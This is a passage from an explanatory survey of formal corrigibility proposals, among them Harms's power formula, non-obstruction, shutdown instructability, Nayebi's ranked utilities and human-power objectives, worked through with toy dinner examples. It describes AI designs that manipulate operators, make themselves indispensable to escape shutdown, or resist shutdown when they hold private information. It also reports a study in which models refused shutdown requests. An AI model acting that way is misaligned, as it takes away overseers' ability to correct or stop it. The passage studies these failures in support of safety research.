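To see how, suppose Q contains two equally likely value systems, one that favours pizza and one that favours chili. Under both, the favourite dish is worth 1, the other dish 0, and a ruined dinner −1. The obedient assistant serves whatever Ana requests. A ruinous assistant can tell which dish she wants. It ruins dinner if she requests that dish, and serves her request if she asks for the other one. The table subtracts the second term from the first in each of the four equally likely cases.

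| Values we judge by (v) | Other values (v′) | Obedient | Ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Pizza | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Pizza | Chili | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Chili | Pizza | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Chili | Chili | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1 |

In the second row, the first term describes an odd evening when Ana asks for pizza but shows every other sign of wanting chili. Both assistants serve pizza, which is worth 1. The second term describes an evening when she wants chili and asks for it. The obedient assistant serves chili, which is worth 0 to someone who favours pizza. The ruinous assistant ruins dinner, which is worth −1, and subtracting −1 adds a point to its score.

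The harm doesn't affect the score in the first and last rows. When v and v′ are the same, both terms describe the same evening, so they cancel however bad dinner is. Every other evening when Ana asks for what she wants is in the subtracted term, where ruining dinner raises the score. Real people nearly always ask for what they want, so the ruinous assistant would ruin nearly every dinner. Harms expected a powerful AI with this goal to make itself impossible to correct, then convert as much of the universe as it could into things that are terrible by the standards of most value systems.

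Harms had originally reasoned that the AI couldn't do much damage through the subtracted term. The AI has no information about v in that term, so it can't pick the outcome that is worst by v, and disobeying v′ would risk lowering the first term. But a ruined dinner is bad by both sets of values, so the AI can do damage without knowing v. It can also check whether the person's request matches what they want, and so do most of its damage where that raises its score.

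The assistant can outscore the obedient assistant, which scores 1/2, without knowing perfectly what Ana wants. If it can tell what she wants with accuracy q, without relying on her request, it scores (3q − 1)/2, which is higher than 1/2 when q is above two-thirds. An AI that knew Ana's habits could easily be more accurate than that.

Harms had noticed a related problem in 2024 but wasn't sure how much it mattered. Suppose a spiteful assistant always serves the requested dish, but prepares it so that anyone who favours the other dish would rate it −1 instead of 0. The first term is 1 and the second averages 0, so this assistant also scores 1. Ana would enjoy her dinners, but the assistant would be working to make them disgusting to people with different tastes.

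Harms found the larger flaw more than a year later, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. He said none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed it, though few had checked the mathematics closely.

### Trying to repair it

The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term and maximise E[v(M(v′, v))]. The obedient assistant then scores 1 and the ruinous one 0. But a score of 0 no longer represents powerlessness, since the fixed assistant scores 1/2 because pizza suits half of the values Ana might have had.

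Without the subtracted term, the AI also favours typical values whenever a request is unclear. Suppose Ana mumbles, and 70% of the weight in Q belongs to value systems that favour pizza. Serving pizza then scores 0.7 and serving chili 0.3. In the original formula, the mumble would have added the same amount to both terms, and those amounts would have cancelled out. Harms worried that most value systems would benefit from an AI with more power to act for them. An AI with ambiguous instructions might therefore accumulate power until its principal clarified them, though it would still have a reason to help the principal speak clearly. One commenter thought the problem might go away if the AI replaced Q with a learned estimate of the short-term goals people tend to have.

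Harms also considered drawing a third set of values, v″, for the subtracted term:

E[v(M(v′, v))] − E[v(M(v″, v′))]

What the assistant detects is now unrelated to the request in both terms, so comparing what it detects with the request no longer helps it. The obedient assistant scores 1/2 and the ruinous one 1/4. Harms thought this change would stop the AI from gaining anything by detecting people's values, but he disliked the extra complexity and the remaining minus sign. The minus sign still causes trouble, because the spiteful assistant scores 1.

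A reviewer of *CAST* suggested halving the subtracted term. If the rest of the original formula stays the same, this works for two dishes, where the obedient assistant scores 3/4 and the ruinous one 1/2. With three equally likely favourites the two tie, and with four or more the ruinous assistant scores higher.

The number of possible values matters for the other repairs too. The table compares a choice between two dishes with a choice among a thousand, where each dish is equally likely to be the favourite.

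| Formula | Obedient, 2 dishes | Ruinous, 2 dishes | Obedient, 1,000 dishes | Ruinous, 1,000 dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.998 |
| No subtracted term | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Third set of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Subtracted term halved | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 1.498 |

With a thousand dishes, both of Harms's repairs still rank the obedient assistant first, but narrowly. A randomly drawn want matches a randomly drawn request once in a thousand times, so an assistant that ruins dinner whenever they match scores almost as well. An AI that maximised either formula perfectly would still obey. A trained AI would only approximate the formula, and training would barely discourage it from ruining dinner whenever people ask for what they want, which is nearly every real dinner. Giving those dinners more weight would help, but the obedient assistant and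 the mind-reader serve the same meal at them, so a designer also needs cases where the request and the want differ to tell the two apart.

### Why the AI can't be assumed ignorant

The ruinous assistant depends on a causal arrow from Ana's values to its behaviour that bypasses her request. It would be convenient to choose the AI using a model of the world without that arrow. In such a model, the assistant learns about Ana's values only from her request, so it can't check whether the two match, and "ruin dinner when they match" isn't a possible policy.

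Harms argues that deleting the arrow doesn't work, because the AI has to run in the real world, where it can see Ana's face and remember last week's dinners. If designers pick the best policy in a model without the arrow, the model doesn't determine what that policy does with this information, so they can't know how the AI will behave. Nate Soares had raised a similar objection to tailcalled's stop button. Harms concludes that designers would have to teach the AI to ignore people's values even when it can detect them, and deleting the arrow doesn't give the AI that motive.

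### What Harms gave up and what he still defends

Harms discarded the formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale. He concluded that people should be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values. He had already warned in 2024 that the formula was certainly wrong and that nobody should build AI training around it. He had more faith in training on well-chosen examples, because people can often spot bad behaviour in a concrete case. A few months before Harms found the flaw, he and Potham had listed a formal metric based on his work as a possible reward for training. It was only one of several methods they listed, so the wider programme can continue without it.

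Harms also became less optimistic about the programme itself. He had hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people to correct it, so that its flaws would shrink with each round. He still thinks it would be easier to recover from building an AI that is nearly corrigible than from building one that nearly has human values. But he now doubts that engineers could reliably approach corrigibility in small steps, because a small change to a neural network could greatly change how corrigible it is. Fixing the last flaws might even require a completely different design.

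Harms's other new worry is that engineers will run out of visible faults to fix. Someone who repairs a noisy engine can test the repair by driving the car, but with a very powerful AI, that final test could be a catastrophe. Engineers therefore need a theory of which warning signs to look for beforehand, which Harms thinks they lack.

He still defends the target in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), arguing that corrigibility is simpler than the whole of morality and that a purely corrigible AI would have no reason to scheme. He concedes that such an AI could concentrate power in the hands of people who misuse it, but considers this a more familiar problem that institutions such as democratic oversight can address. Hudson makes the related point that openness to correction would also let someone replace an AI's socially beneficial goal with one that serves private interests.

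The formula's failure weakens the case that corrigibility is a simple concept, since one of Harms's key claims was that his intuition was easy to turn into mathematics. It doesn't show that the target is a bad one. Harms wrote in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026) that, to a first approximation, nobody understands corrigibility, "including me". He expects formal mathematics to play a limited part in building AI with current methods, but values it as a way to test intuitions. His own formula served that purpose, because it was precise enough for him to discover that it was wrong.

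### Newer formal definitions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines corrigibility without measuring power over many possible values. It uses separate utilities for obeying commands, keeping the off switch within people's reach, and doing the ordinary task. The paper proves that an agent with these utilities is corrigible in a single-step game, and that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, so an AI can have either without the other. The AI that empties the pantry as instructed and the one that donates the cans are examples of these two cases.

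Hudson's approach converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates. As Harms reads it, the converted AI works out what an AI with the original goal would do, then does the same thing with one bit flipped, so that it no longer blocks updates. Harms objects that a clever AI with the original goal could realise that it was only part of this calculation. If you knew someone would do the opposite of whatever you chose, you would choose the opposite of what you wanted. Hudson replied that the converted AI does its own reasoning and knows that it is corrigible. He added that the method's safety benefits depend on the AI being short-sighted and not getting round this by cooperating with its past or future versions. Harms wasn't persuaded, and asked Hudson to distinguish this narrow property from corrigibility as a whole.

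Harms has also paid for a new attempt at a general definition. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 for eight weeks' work. They plan to define corrigibility using things researchers can measure, such as system prompts and records of people correcting an AI. They will then try to prove that corrigibility, so defined, leads to properties such as accepting shutdown, and check the proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker. Harms found their proposal promising but wasn't sure they would make progress.

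## Requiring that the AI never obstruct or escape the person

Harms's formula failed because the ruinous assistant could score more by making dinner worse. Instead of asking an AI to maximise anything, a designer can set a minimum that it must not let people fall below. Alex Turner proposed a minimum of this kind in 2020 and called it non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal G in the set, a person pursuing G does at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off:

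V_G(on) ≥ V_G(off)

V_G is how well she can expect to do by the standards of G if she behaves as someone with that goal would.

Suppose Ana's possible goals are pizza and chili, and either dish is worth 0.6 to her if she cooks it herself.

| | Goal: pizza | Goal: chili | Obstructs Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Obedient | 1 | 1 | No |
| Mind-reader | 1 | 1 | No |
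| Persuader | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Ruinous | −1 | −1 | Yes |

The persuader fails because we judge the evening by Ana's original goal, even after the persuader has talked her out of it. The adviser that warned her about contaminated chilies passes, since she would have done badly if she had cooked them. But a lie that left her better off by her original goal would also pass.

Requiring a minimum for every goal is stricter than requiring one for the average. If we gave pizza 80% of the weight, the fixed assistant would raise Ana's average from 0.6 to 0.8, which would count as a gain in average power. Non-obstruction still rules this assistant out, because when Ana wants chili, she is worse off than she would be without it.

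Turner uses this idea to explain why anyone wants corrigible AI. Ideally, an AI would make things go well by Ana's actual goal, but its designers don't know that goal, and she may not either. So they should want an AI that would also have served her acceptably if her goal had been different, which Turner describes as a counterfactual form of alignment. Letting her correct the AI is a practical way to get this, but an AI can be non-obstructive without being correctable, or correctable without being non-obstructive. An AI that hid, paid for the electricity it used and left everyone alone would obstruct nobody, though nobody could correct it. Another might accept every correction but still obstruct people by acting too fast for anyone to correct it in time.

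### What the comparison depends on

The result depends on which goals are in the set. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switch on an AI, and an AI that prevents torture obstructs torturers, so someone has to leave such goals out. The definition also covers only one person. If Ana and Ben both want the last chilies, an assistant that helps Ana may leave Ben worse off than he would have been without it.

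Whether an AI meets the requirement also depends on what would happen with the AI off. If Ana's cooker breaks, both dishes are worth 0 without an assistant, so the fixed assistant no longer counts as obstructing her. Similarly, if another AI were about to kill everyone, an AI that killed them first would meet the requirement. The result also depends on when the comparison starts. After a year of having her dinners made for her, Ana may cook so badly that her own chili is worth only 0.3. An assistant that serves chili worth 0.4 then meets the requirement if we compare tonight with and without it, but not if we compare it with a year in which she never had an assistant.

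Finally, we need to know how Ana would behave with each goal. Suppose she finds it hard to contradict the assistant, and asks for chili on only half the evenings when she wants it. Then even the obedient assistant obstructs her, because those evenings are worth 0.5 on average and she could have had 0.6 by cooking. Nobody has a model that predicts a person's behaviour under every goal, and real people may not have goals consistent enough to put into the formula. Turner offered non-obstruction as a way to analyse designs and didn't claim that anyone could build it into an AI directly.

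### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt worked out what an AI has to do to be non-obstructive when the only instruction is a request to shut down. As before, H = 0 is the human's request and S = 0 means that the AI has stopped, which includes any subagents it created. The helper that kept cooking after tailcalled's AI shut down would therefore count as a failure to stop. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

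- **Obedience.** As defined earlier, the AI always stops under do(H = 0).
- **Vigilance.** She asks whenever stopping would be better for her on average, given what she knows: E[U | her information] < E[U under do(S = 0) | her information]. The AI must behave in a way that makes this certain. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- **Caution.** Stopping the AI leaves her at or above the neutral level on average: E[U under do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

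Without the caution condition, an AI could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant human has no reason to ask an AI to stop if stopping it would cause a disaster.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Carey (2024) writes out each step in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. An example with two kinds of evening illustrates the proof.

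| What Ana notices | Probability | U if the assistant continues | U if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A smell of burning | 0.1 | −50 | −1 |

When Ana smells burning, she asks the assistant to stop (vigilance), and it does (obedience), so those evenings are worth −1, the same as under do(S = 0). On the other evenings, she lets it continue only because continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. She therefore does at least as well on average as if it always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping would average at least 0. Here, always stopping would average 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, and the actual average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5.

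The theorem is about averages, so some evenings can still go badly. Whether Ana counts as vigilant also depends on what she knows. If she had no sense of smell, all evenings would seem the same to her, and letting the assistant continue would average −1.4. To be vigilant, she would have to stop it every night and get only 0.35. If fires were half as common, continuing would average 1.3, and she would be right to let it run even though her kitchen sometimes burned. So when an AI tells people more about what it is going to do, they can stay safe with fewer shutdowns.

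### What happens if she changes her mind

To connect this to non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt change the human's utility function and how she responds to the AI, then check whether she still does at least as well as she would if the AI stopped. They prove that an AI passes this test for every change that preserves her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Michael Dennis had similarly suggested in a comment to Turner that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

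One direction of the proof repeats the argument about the burning kitchen without the last step. For the other direction, suppose the AI would disobey in one rare situation. We can then give the human a utility function with an enormous penalty for being disobeyed there, so that she would have been better off if the AI had stopped. The same argument works if she would fail to ask when she should. If Ana misses one fire in ten, her average utility is still about 3, but if a missed fire lowered her utility by 1,000 instead of 50, the average would be about −6.5. This is why the definition requires certainty rather than a high probability.

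The theorem also explains why the mind-reader did so well in the first table. That table contained only two goals, and the mind-reader can satisfy both without listening to Ana. If the set also includes the goal of having the assistant do as she says, the mind-reader obstructs Ana when she has that goal.

Turner compares an AI with never having switched it on, while Carey and Everitt's baseline, do(S = 0), stops an AI that has already been acting. Suppose an assistant breaks Ana's cooker and then serves her dinners worth 0.1. She would get nothing if it were stopped now, but would have had 0.6 if it had never been switched on. The assistant satisfies Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, so they need the separate condition of caution to exclude AIs that make themselves indispensable.

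### Stopping without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires someone to supervise the AI constantly. Carey and Everitt therefore consider an alternative, *shutdown alignment*, in which the AI shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whether or not the human asks. The same proof shows that a shutdown aligned AI benefits the human if it is also cautious. Every shutdown instructable AI is shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true.

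Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation and half don't. If the chat continues, U is 1 for those who value it and −1 for those who don't. If the bot shuts down, U is 0. A respectful bot leaves users alone to decide and does what they ask, so U averages 1/2. A second bot confuses users so that they ask for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. U again averages 1/2, and this bot is shutdown aligned because it stops for exactly the users who want it to.

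Suppose that users care only whether the bot follows their instructions, and score it 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The second bot scores −1, while a bot that always shut down would average 0, since half the users ask it to shut down. So an AI can be shutdown aligned and still obstruct people. Carey and Everitt conclude that shutdown instructability protects autonomy better, although shutdown alignment needs less supervision. They also show that the two are nearly equivalent for an AI that is cautious, can reliably shut itself down, doesn't always do so, and is sufficiently unsure what the human wants. Such an AI can be shutdown aligned only by keeping her vigilant and following the requests she actually makes.

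Carey and Everitt then compare four ways to build an AI. Armstrong's utility indifference and Taylor's causal version both remove the AI's incentive to influence the shutdown request, but the AI may have another reason to manipulate people. In one example, manipulating the operator earns the AI extra reward even if the request stays the same. Both designs manipulate him, so he sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown he needs, and his expected utility is −1/4.

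In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what she does. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person wants one of three things and the AI can garble her request. The AI does so because it thinks it can decode the garbled version and expects to do slightly better that way. If it is wrong about how the garbling works, her expected utility is −2/3. An AI that didn't interfere and did what she asked would have given her 2/3.

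| Design | What Carey and Everitt prove, under further assumptions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | It obeys the requests people actually make | Manipulation; subagents that won't stop |
| Causal indifference | It is fully shutdown instructable | Manipulation |
| CIRL | It is shutdown aligned if it can learn what the person wants | Overconfidence about what her requests mean |
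| Constrained optimisation | It is fully shutdown instructable if any available policy is | It needs to know the person's utility function |

Carey and Everitt's own proposal is constrained optimisation, in which the AI maximises an ordinary reward but may choose only among policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. The proof that these policies meet the definition is immediate, because the constraints are the definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could tell the AI to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and hope that methods such as having AI advisers debate a plan could bring people close to vigilance even if designers don't know that function, but they expect some existing methods to fall short.

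### How vigilant people are

The vigilance condition is the weakest part of the theorem when we apply it to real people. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that vigilance decays when someone monitors a process that rarely requires action. People also tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. So the safer Ana's assistant becomes, the worse she is likely to be at noticing the one evening when she should stop it. Other people override machines that are right, which the theorem allows, but they lose the machine's benefit.

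Noticing a problem may not be enough for an overseer to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists other requirements, including permission, the right skills, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to take responsibility. An employee who understands that a system is failing may still hesitate to halt it if the company would lose a day's work. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This helps ensure that the system obeys, but the overseer still needs the judgement to use the button.

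An AI may also disobey. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models with six kinds of shutdown request and examined the reasons they gave for carrying on. On command-line tasks, the most common reason, given in 38.6% of refusals, was that the request looked suspicious. On software tasks, the models said in 14.4% of refusals that the work was nearly finished. H stands for the human's own request, so an AI that refuses a genuine request because it looks forged is disobedient under Carey and Everitt's definition. Doubting a suspicious request may still be sensible, since a stranger could have sent it.

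An AI can also satisfy the theorem while influencing people a great deal. Carey and Everitt point out that it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human wouldn't stop it, because she would be better off on the whole. The persuader can also satisfy the theorem if stopping it means Ana gets no dinner, because she prefers pizza to nothing. It met Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD requirement for the same reason. The theorem only protects her from being worse off than she would be after a shutdown, so she could still lose control over what she wants.

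It even gives an AI a reason to influence people, because the AI has to make sure they ask when they should. This conflicts with the older requirement that an AI never try to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that requirement, since it may be good for an AI to encourage people to stop it if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### Ranking the AI's goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi tries to get corrigible behaviour without giving the AI a human utility function. The AI plays a game in which it can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or shut itself off. It has five separate utilities, each weighted less than the one before.

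| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the AI says is true; −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus a penalty for changing what is achievable |
| Task | The ordinary reward, which always lies between −B and B |

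The weights have to be far enough apart that lower utilities can never outweigh higher ones. Suppose B = 1 and an irreversible action always has an impact penalty of at least 0.1. Then weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. If the AI acts without approval, it loses 2 × 34 = 68 points compared with waiting. In return, it could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 67. In tailcalled's formula, the assistant disabled its button when dinner was worth 100 points. Nayebi's AI can't do that, because the task's utility is limited and has a small weight.

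The low-impact term adapts *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020. Designers choose a varied set of auxiliary goals, which need not be anybody's real goals. The AI pays a penalty equal to the average change that its action makes in how achievable they are:

penalty = average of |expected value if the AI does nothing − expected value after the action|

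Suppose the two auxiliary goals are having chilies in the house and a working oven. If the assistant uses up the last chilies, the first value falls from 1 to 0 and the second stays the same, so the penalty is 0.5. If there were no chilies and it bought some, the penalty would also be 0.5. Non-obstruction treats these actions differently, because it allows an AI to improve people's options. Penalising changes in both directions discourages an AI from gathering power, but also from giving Ana more choice.

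The penalty depends on what "does nothing" means. The extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compares outcomes with the world exactly as it is now. If Ben is about to eat the last chilies, the assistant incurs a penalty for letting him, so it has a reason to stop him. Researchers call such an AI clingy. The workshop version, published in February 2026, compares outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing at this step. Ben would have eaten the chilies anyway, so the assistant incurs no penalty. However, the assistant could talk him into eating them. By the time he eats them, he would do so even if the assistant did nothing at that step, so it escapes the penalty unless the auxiliary goals look further ahead.

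Nayebi proves that an AI that maximises the weighted sum will always wait for approval, keep the off switch working and tell the truth, however much it knows. In earlier models of AIs with off switches, deference depended on the AI's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that in those models, private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown. Nayebi's AI values waiting in itself, so private information doesn't give it a reason to resist.

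Waiting for the person's decision helps only if she decides well. If Ana approves everything without reading it, waiting won't stop the assistant from burning down the kitchen. Nayebi's proof that the AI benefits people therefore assumes vigilance and caution, and relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem. Truthfulness gives Ana limited protection, since true statements can still mislead her. Nayebi expects the low-impact term to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but that doesn't cover a reversible outcome such as one pizza dinner. The deference term would also penalise an assistant that noticed a fire and shut itself off without waiting for her.

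Nayebi extends the results to many rounds, to AIs that create other AIs, and to utilities the AI has learned imperfectly. The conditions are very restrictive. Together, they require the AI to be extremely short-sighted, valuing a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. To guarantee a net benefit, every safe round must also earn at least B on the task, which is the most any round can earn, and even then the formula would leave no room for error. The single-round theorem is much more useful as a guide to design.

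### Remaining in control

An AI could treat people badly until a certain date and still pass a test of what they can attain on that date. Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" from "the humans will remain in control". Only the first allows an AI to disempower people now and give them back their power much later. Suppose an assistant locks Ana out of her kitchen in January and returns the key on 31 December. If we measure her options only after she has the key back, we would wrongly conclude that the assistant never obstructed her.

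Applying the test at every moment deals with the locked kitchen. One commenter told Byrnes that a preference for people to be in control at all future times still seems to be a preference about the future. But tailcalled pointed out in another comment that even a complete record of what happens isn't enough to define control.

Byrnes had suggested ranking possible histories. The best is one in which he doesn't press the off switch, the next best is one in which he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one in which he presses it and the AI stays on. tailcalled objected that an AI with these preferences would try to manipulate or force him into not pressing the switch. The ranking rewards a match between pressing the switch and the AI turning off, but Byrnes wants pressing the switch to cause the AI to turn off. Whether he can turn the AI off depends on what would happen if he wanted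 to, even in a history where he never wants to. tailcalled concluded that "we should seek a causal, counterfactual utility function".

Byrnes replied that the concept he had in mind for the AI would involve causality and counterfactuals. He proposed that an AI learn what "the humans will remain in control" means much as people learn what "going to the football game" means, and then score its plans partly by how well they fit that concept. Another commenter complained that this was too abstract to test, and asked how the AI would weigh control against its other goals. Byrnes said he didn't know how to formalise it, and that it was still a hard, open question what the AI would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

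## Making human power the AI's objective

Byrnes wanted an AI to value people remaining in control, but he had no formula for it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) offers one, for an AI whose only objective is to raise the power of everyone it affects, at every future moment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from explicit requirements. Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham has written about corrigibility with Harms.

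The AI in these papers relies on a model of how the world works and a model of how each person would behave under each of many possible goals. It doesn't know which goals people actually have and doesn't try to guess. Turner's non-obstruction also compared how well a person would do under many goals, but it only set a minimum, whereas this AI tries to maximize human power.

### Measuring one person's power

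A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the evenings that end with Ana eating chili. For each goal, the AI estimates Ana's capability, C, which is how likely she would be to reach the goal if she pursued it:

C = 1 if she has reached the goal, and otherwise γ × the average of C one step later

γ is a number just below 1, so a goal that takes longer to reach counts for slightly less. If events end without her reaching the goal, C is 0.

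In the 2025 paper, the AI assumes that people sometimes act from habit, and otherwise tend to choose better options but make mistakes. It also assumes that they have expectations about each other, which come partly from social norms. For example, if people expect others to drive on the right, they will mostly do the same. An AI that drove on the left would cause collisions and make almost all of people's goals harder to reach, so it has a reason to follow the norm.

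Ana's power, in bits, combines her capabilities for all the goals:

power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

Someone who is sure to reach any one of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly for symmetry, because having one of k outcomes happen at random then scores −log₂ k, the negative of the score for complete control over them.

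Suppose the possible goals are pizza and chili. The obedient assistant gives Ana log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and the fixed assistant gives her log₂(1 + 0) = 0. The assistant that secretly tosses a coin gives her log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1. The ruinous assistant scored higher than the obedient one under Harms's formula, but it comes last here because Ana can't reach either goal and this formula has no subtracted term that could raise its score.

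The mind-reader also scores 1 bit, provided that the signs it reads count as part of how Ana pursues a goal. The persuader scores 1 bit too, because the formula measures what would happen if Ana pursued chili, and if she kept pursuing it, she would ask for it and get it. This objective neither rewards nor penalizes an AI for changing what she wants.

### Sharing power between people

The AI could simply add up everyone's power, but it might then give a lot to a few people. Heitzig and Potham instead use

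P = −log₂ (2^(−ξ × Ana's power) + 2^(−ξ × Ben's power) + …)

where ξ (xi) is greater than 0 and sets how much the AI dislikes inequality. With ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, each person adds 1 ÷ (C₁² + C₂² + …) to the total in brackets. We can call this total the shortfall, since the AI tries to keep it low. A person with little power adds a lot to it, and a person with a great deal of power adds almost nothing.

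Suppose one assistant cooks for both Ana and Ben, each of whom might want pizza or chili. It can listen carefully to Ana and choose Ben's dish at random, or divide its attention and get each order right 70% of the time.

| Plan | Ana's power | Ben's power | Sum of their power | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to Ana | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Divide attention | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 1.02 + 1.02 = 2.04 |

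An assistant that added up their power would attend to Ana. One that counted correct dinners would too, because it would get 75% right instead of 70%. Aversion to inequality changes the choice to Ben, because his gain then outweighs Ana's loss.

Heitzig and Potham prove that this formula protects a person's last real choice. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, enough to choose between two goals. If k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, nothing the AI does for k other people can make up for reducing one person to 0 bits. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1, which gives k = 1, so the AI won't take away Ana's last choice to help Ben, however much Ben would gain.

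But the AI would take away Ana's last choice to help two people if each could then choose among more than four goals. In a city, the protection nearly disappears. If a million other people had 1 bit each, the AI would take away Ana's last choice to raise everyone else's power by about 1.5 millionths of a bit. To rule out every such trade with a million people, ξ would have to be about 20.

### Adding up over time and chance

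The AI's long-term score combines P over all future moments and all the ways the future might go:

L = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of [the sum over moments of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP)]^ρ

Here t is the number of steps ahead, and γᵣ is below 1, so the distant future counts for less. A positive η (eta) makes the AI prefer steady power over time. If η = 1 and we ignore the discount, two days at 2 bits add ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 to the sum, while a day at 1 bit and a day at 3 bits add ½ + ⅛ = 0.625, and a larger sum is worse. A positive ρ (rho) makes the AI prefer a predictable amount of power to a gamble. Because the objective counts every moment, an assistant that locked Ana out of her kitchen until 31 December would lose points for every month the door stayed locked.

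The 2026 paper proves theorems about what form the formula must take to meet certain requirements. Some of these requirements recur at nearly every stage. Each total must increase continuously with its inputs. If two situations agree about one goal, person or moment, that shared part must not affect which situation ranks higher. Rankings must also stay the same when every goal takes longer to reach by the same factor, a requirement the paper calls delay invariance.

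| Stage | Further requirements | What they force |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Only the probabilities of events matter; C is 0 only if the goal is out of reach and 1 only once the person has reached it; before that, only capabilities at the next step matter | An average of next-step capabilities, apart from changes of scale |
| Power over goals | Labels don't matter; adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A sum with one term per goal |
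| | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | With delay invariance, terms of the form C^ζ with ζ > 1 |
| | Power over unrelated parts of life adds up | A logarithm |
| Power across people | Only each individual's power matters, not their identity; adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | A sum with one term per person |
| | Shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total; or else some losses outweigh any gain to an equally powerful person | With delay invariance, terms of the form −2^(−ξ × power) with ξ > 0 |
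| | For one person, power over unrelated parts of life adds up | A logarithm |
| Time | Only P at each moment matters; adding an all-powerful last moment changes nothing; adding the same first moment to two futures doesn't change their ranking; earlier power is better; for one person and one step, unrelated parts add up | A discount between 0 and 1, and a formula that dislikes unevenness, likes it or is neutral |
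| Chance | Only the probabilities of different futures matter; for one person and one step, unrelated parts add up | A formula that dislikes risk, likes it or is neutral |

The theorems for time and chance each allow three attitudes, and Heitzig and Potham choose aversion because they want the AI to reduce unevenness and uncertainty. They assume aversion to inequality between people. For capability, they choose the simplest formula that the requirements allow. The formula therefore depends on certain values, and someone who rejects those values can reject it. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal rights that every individual should have.

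### Why the AI maximises only softly

The AI chooses its actions at random, weighted toward those with higher scores. Each extra bit of expected long-term power multiplies the odds of an action by 2^β. With the settings from the 2025 experiment, and counting only tonight's power, the assistant would choose to divide its attention between Ana and Ben about 75% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and its estimates depend on models that may be wrong. An AI that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice whatever the measure left out. Soft maximisation doesn't push the score that far, but Heitzig and Potham point out that a soft maximiser holding a switch that destroys the world would press it with some small probability. They suggest the AI might plan as if it were going to make many mistakes, then make fewer when it acts.

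### What such an AI would do

Both papers work through simple situations. In one, the AI can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. If it does A without asking, she has 0 bits of power. If it promises to do A when she presses one button and B when she presses the other, she has 1 bit, assuming she makes no mistakes. If it plans the same responses but doesn't tell her which button does what, she presses at random and gets what she wants half the time, which gives her −1 bit. So the AI makes the promise. In the 2025 paper, its incentive to do so comes from modelling people as if they expected the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this model because it creates that incentive, not because it is realistic.

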